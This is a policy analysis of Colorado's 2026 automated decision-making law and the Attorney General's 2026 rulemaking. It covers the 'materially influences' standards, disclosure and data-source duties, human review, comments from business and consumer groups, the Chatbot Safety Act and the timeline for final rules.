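Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time assistant attorney general. Legislative staff had first estimated $100,403 and 0.8 of a position. They halved the staffing figure after the department lowered its estimate of the work, according to the Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (McLeer, 2026).

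The money is for consulting the public and writing rules. Armstrong and Vivek budgeted nothing for the following year because they expected only a minimal increase in complaints, which the department could handle with its existing staff. They also assumed businesses would obey the law and courts would see few new cases. They may be right, but few complaints could also mean that people don't know what they should have received.

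### Easier to enforce, but less to enforce

The office should find violations of the new duties much easier to prove because the main duties are specific. It can show that a landlord failed to send a disclosure within 30 days without expert testimony about what a reasonable company would have done. There can still be disputes about coverage, as in the deposit case. The Colorado House Democrats defended the bill by arguing that people deserve to know when companies use the technology and "deserve a chance to correct inaccurate information". The disclosures could also help with discrimination claims, since a rejected applicant who learns that software was involved, and who made it, knows where to start investigating.

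The Attorney General has no power under the Act to make a company improve the real-world outcomes of its AI. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the revision shifts attention from the technology to those outcomes, which is true of what triggers a disclosure.

If a Denver employer's software ranks applicants over fifty near the bottom, the 2026 Act does not require the employer to assess the software for discrimination. The employer must tell each rejected applicant about the software and offer a review where commercially reasonable. Each applicant sees only one result, so the pattern shows up only when someone compares hundreds of results, which the Act does not require anyone to do.

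Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, have asked the Attorney General's office for stronger rules. Rules can make the disclosures more useful, but they cannot easily restore a duty that legislators deliberately removed. The 2024 Act's assessments might also have fallen short, since companies would have assessed themselves. But they were the part of the law meant to find discrimination before anyone sued, and the 2026 Act mostly leaves it to the people who were turned down to find it.

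## Writing the rules, June to December 2026

The Attorney General's office had about seven and a half months to write rules, from the governor's signature on May 14 to January 1, 2027. It took informal comments from June 15 to July 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) page. It filed draft rules on August 11. It promised that by September 23 it would release a revised draft taking account of comments sent by September 4.

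The revised version, known as the interim draft, came out on October 6. Comments were due by October 26, the day of the public hearing. The office had apparently not published final rules by November 20. On that day, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described California's rules on similar software as finalized but relied on the statute to explain Colorado's requirements.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

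The Act covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. In June the Colorado Attorney General (2026) invited comments on this test, on costs, and on how the Act would affect businesses. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a narrower test, pointing out that California regulates such software only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

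In August the office offered two ways of deciding when an output is more than a de minimis (trivial) factor, as the statute requires, and asked the public to choose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets them out:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When a factor is de minimis | Its effect on the outcome is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It is not a "substantial factor" in the decision |
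| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if the other factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that the output did not matter | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never looked at it or decided against it; a documented and consistently applied cut-off settled the matter; other persuasive evidence of independent judgment | The decision-maker reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, understood the subject and had authority to decide |

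Under both standards, the office would presume material influence if software produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. The office would also presume material influence if the software screened the information that reached the decision-maker. A company could rebut the presumption with the evidence in the table's last row.

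Suppose an employer is hiring an accountant, and the software scores one applicant 31 out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, reads the application, notices that the applicant has two years of experience when the advertisement asked for about five, and rejects the applicant. The presumption applies under both standards because the recruiter saw a low score and then made a decision that matched it.

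Under Standard 1 the employer would have trouble rebutting it. The recruiter looked at the score first, so there is no earlier judgment on record, and "about five years" is too loose to be a cut-off. The employer would need other persuasive evidence that the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. Without that evidence, the Act applies, and the applicant must receive a disclosure and the chance to ask for human review.

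Under Standard 2 the employer would probably succeed. The recruiter read the whole application, knew what the job involved, had the authority to decide and found a reason for rejection that did not come from the software. The applicant would then receive no disclosure under the Act and might never learn that there was a score.

A score can change how a recruiter reads an application. Two years of experience may look worse next to a 31 than next to an 85. The weakness of Standard 2 is that an employer can meet it by showing that the recruiter read enough to make an independent decision, even if the recruiter saw the score first. Standard 1 is better on this point because it gives employers a reason to have recruiters record their view before they open the score, though many would find that slow.

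The standards should give the same result if the recruiter never opens the application because the software ranked it too low. The software has decided what the recruiter sees and nobody has reviewed the rest, so the employer has little evidence to rebut the presumption.

### The choice of Standard 2

The office adopted Standard 2 in the interim draft. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, had predicted in August that this standard would make it easier for companies to argue that their software fell outside the Act. The office also kept one idea from Standard 1 by letting a company rebut the presumption if it shows that it applied a hard cut-off consistently.

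This brings Colorado closer to California than the wording of the two laws suggests. Zweifel-Keegan explains that software falls outside California's rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Standard 2 uses much the same criteria. Colorado's Act still applies to more organizations because it covers nonprofits and has no minimum size, whereas California's rules exclude many smaller businesses.

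A legal argument against the choice is that Standard 2 comes close to restoring a phrase that legislators removed. The 2024 Act covered software that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and legislators replaced that phrase with "non-de minimis factor" in 2026. Standard 2 treats a factor as de minimis if it is not substantial. The office could answer that the output must also affect the outcome, and that a score probably did not affect it if the recruiter had good independent reasons to ignore the score.

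Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Standard 2 but objected to the accompanying presumption that the software influenced a reviewer who agreed with it. Crenshaw argued that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for unrelated reasons.

That is correct but incomplete. Suppose the software gives low scores to 80 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter who ignores the scores also rejects 80. Even if the two sets of judgments were unrelated, about 64 applicants would have both a low score and a rejection.

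But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The employer, unlike the rejected applicant, has the recruiter's notes and knows how the hiring process works. Crenshaw also argued that the presumption removes the incentive for human review. This seems wrong under Standard 2, because a careful review rebuts the presumption.

Deleting the condition about agreement would, by itself, widen the presumption to include cases in which the recruiter decided against the score. The Chamber proposed making Standard 2's factors the whole test. It also wanted the office to confirm that simple "if-then" tools, such as an automatic check of whether an applicant meets an income limit, are not covered.

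Under either standard, employers must give notice before they use covered software, but they may not know whether a score materially influenced a decision until the recruiter has made it. A cautious employer would post the notice for everyone.

### What a rejected applicant would learn

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft made the restored duty to give principal reasons fairly demanding. A company could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies", but it could say that the decision rested on the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a particular fact, such as a credit score of 580, led to automatic denial, the company would have to disclose it.

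The draft also covered inferences that software makes about people. If an employer rejected someone because software had inferred the person's socioeconomic status from past jobs and home address, the letter would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the letter would have to include the score.

The draft's disclosure requirement could affect companies' choice of software. A company would violate the requirement if it could not explain how the software influenced a decision or used the person's data. An employer using a ranking model that nobody can explain would therefore risk a violation whenever the model contributed to a rejection. The draft let companies withhold trade secrets if they told the person they were doing so, but this exception would not help a company that had no explanation to withhold.

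Some commenters wanted more precise reasons. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the interim draft, gives the example of an employer whose letter says it considered "employment information". An applicant can do little with that. If the letter instead says that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record or dispute how the employer counted.

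The main dispute with business was over disclosing where personal data came from. A person who asks for more information is entitled to know the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data. The August draft required companies to name each source, including data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies. If a broker had bought the data elsewhere, the company also had to name the original source.

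The interim draft still required companies to name their sources and added a presumption that a company knows the sources its vendors use. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and asked the office to accept general descriptions such as "public records". Crenshaw argued that the statute would not need to mention categories if companies had to name every source.

That argument is weak because "rental history" is a category of data, while the company that supplied it is a source. A tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction needs the supplier's name to get the file corrected. The Chamber has a better case on sources further up the supply chain, since a landlord may have no practical way to find out where a broker's supplier got its records.

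The office made two other changes to the rules on personal data. The interim draft states, as the Act does, that people cannot have scores, predictions or opinions corrected, which the August draft's rule on correction had left out. People could still see their scores, though the Chamber objected that this might let them work out how a proprietary model operates. The interim draft also gives companies fifteen days to list every third party that holds relevant data the company lacks. The Chamber asked that companies have forty-five days and be required to name only their direct supplier.

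### Software built on other software

One company may build a hiring application on another company's language model, and an employer may then add its own settings. The August draft called the application's maker a "midstream developer" if it put covered software into its own covered product. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on to its customers.

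The company in the middle may have little to pass on, because the maker of a general-purpose model does not have to provide documentation unless it offers the model for consequential decisions. The draft allows for this by requiring the company to obtain documents only "to the extent possible". An employer could receive good instructions for the application and none for the model inside it.

In August, the office asked whether developers should have to disclose how they tested their products, or state that they had not tested them. It also asked who should send the disclosure to a job applicant when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The applicant may have dealt only with the agency, even though the employer made the decision. The August draft did not settle the staffing question.

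### Human review

The August draft set out a detailed procedure for the Act's right to "meaningful human review". Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer needed relevant training and protection from retaliation, and could not use automated decision-making software in the review. The company had 45 days to answer with specific reasons, and had to record the evidence and the reviewer's justification. Where possible, it had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review.

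Under the August draft, a company that refused a review as commercially unreasonable would have to prove that claim with evidence such as the review's cost, the company's size and the harm to the person. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the office would presume that a review was reasonable.

In one of the draft's examples, a property manager refuses to renew a lease because of past violations of the rental agreement. Investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software used in the decision did not have that information. Running the software again would be pointless, so a person has to look at the tenant's evidence. The draft presumes that this review is reasonable because the tenant is losing housing, and the manager can refuse it only by proving that it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

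In another example, the company has to do much less. A store's software rejects a customer for a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and stops there. The draft says no substantive review of the underlying evidence is necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that reviewers consider relevant, available primary evidence. If the credit score was based on a mistake, this review would not find it.

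Crenshaw argued that the interim draft was still too prescriptive, saying the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also has requirements on primary evidence and on not defaulting to the software, which give the office some basis for rules about what a review involves.

### Comments from both sides

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had answered the office's questions in July (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). The three filed again on October 26, and Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified at the hearing that day. The groups called the draft rules a positive step, but Williams said that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The choice of Standard 2 makes this concern understandable, because the protections apply only to decisions that the Act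 covers.

Business groups got much of what they wanted on coverage but less on the disclosures. As a result, fewer people may receive a disclosure, but those who do should learn a good deal from it. Crenshaw acknowledged that the interim draft contained "constructive revisions" in response to earlier comments.

The other main business complaint was the short period for compliance. On the day of the hearing, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies, banks and others had asked the office to reconsider it. The Chamber wanted the rules to apply no sooner than twelve months after their final publication. Failing that, it asked for a grace period or staged dates. It also complained that the office had published no figures for the cost of compliance.

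The office kept the January 1 date. In a letter accompanying the interim draft, it said the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that the statement defined neither phrase and did not bind anyone in the future. Crenshaw asked the office to write the statement into the rules.

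Businesses have reason to want something firmer than a letter. But a twelve-month delay in the rules would not have delayed the Act itself, so companies would have spent a year with less guidance. A delay in enforcement would have helped them more, and the federal standstill already provides one for now.

### Chatbots

The same set of rules covers House Bill 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, which also applies from January 1. It requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI, protect minors from sexual content and emotional dependence, and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also report to the Attorney General every year. The Chatbot Safety Act does not require rules, but the Attorney General decided to write some, partly because the law gives little detail about what the annual report should contain. According to MultiState's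 *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, a chatbot on a screen would have to display its AI disclaimer throughout the conversation.

### From the hearing to final rules

Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act sets the remaining steps. The office adopts a final text, which can differ from the interim draft. State agencies normally need an opinion from the Attorney General that their rules are lawful, so here the office reviews its own rules. The Secretary of State then publishes the rules in the Colorado Register, which comes out on the 10th and 25th of each month.

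A rule takes effect twenty days after publication, or on a later date stated in the rule. To be in force on January 1, the final rules would have to appear in the December 10 issue, for which agencies normally file by the end of November. Rules published on December 25 could take effect on January 14 at the earliest.

A gap of two weeks would probably cause little trouble, because an employer that rejects someone on January 1 has until January 31 to send the disclosure, and the rules would be in force by then. A longer delay would be more awkward. State law generally gives agencies 180 days after a hearing to adopt rules, which here means until April 24, 2027, but the 2026 Act requires the Attorney General to adopt the mandatory ones by January 1.

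### A new Attorney General

Weiser's term as Attorney General ends on January 12, 2027, when Weiser becomes governor and Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state since 2019, takes over the office. Weiser will be Attorney General for only the first eleven days of the new law.

Griswold will inherit any rules that Weiser has adopted and can change them only through another round of notice, comments and a hearing. The promise to concentrate on egregious and intentional violations is a statement of policy, which Griswold can drop without any formal procedure. Changes to the Act itself would have to pass the legislature and then go to Weiser, who as governor could sign or veto them.
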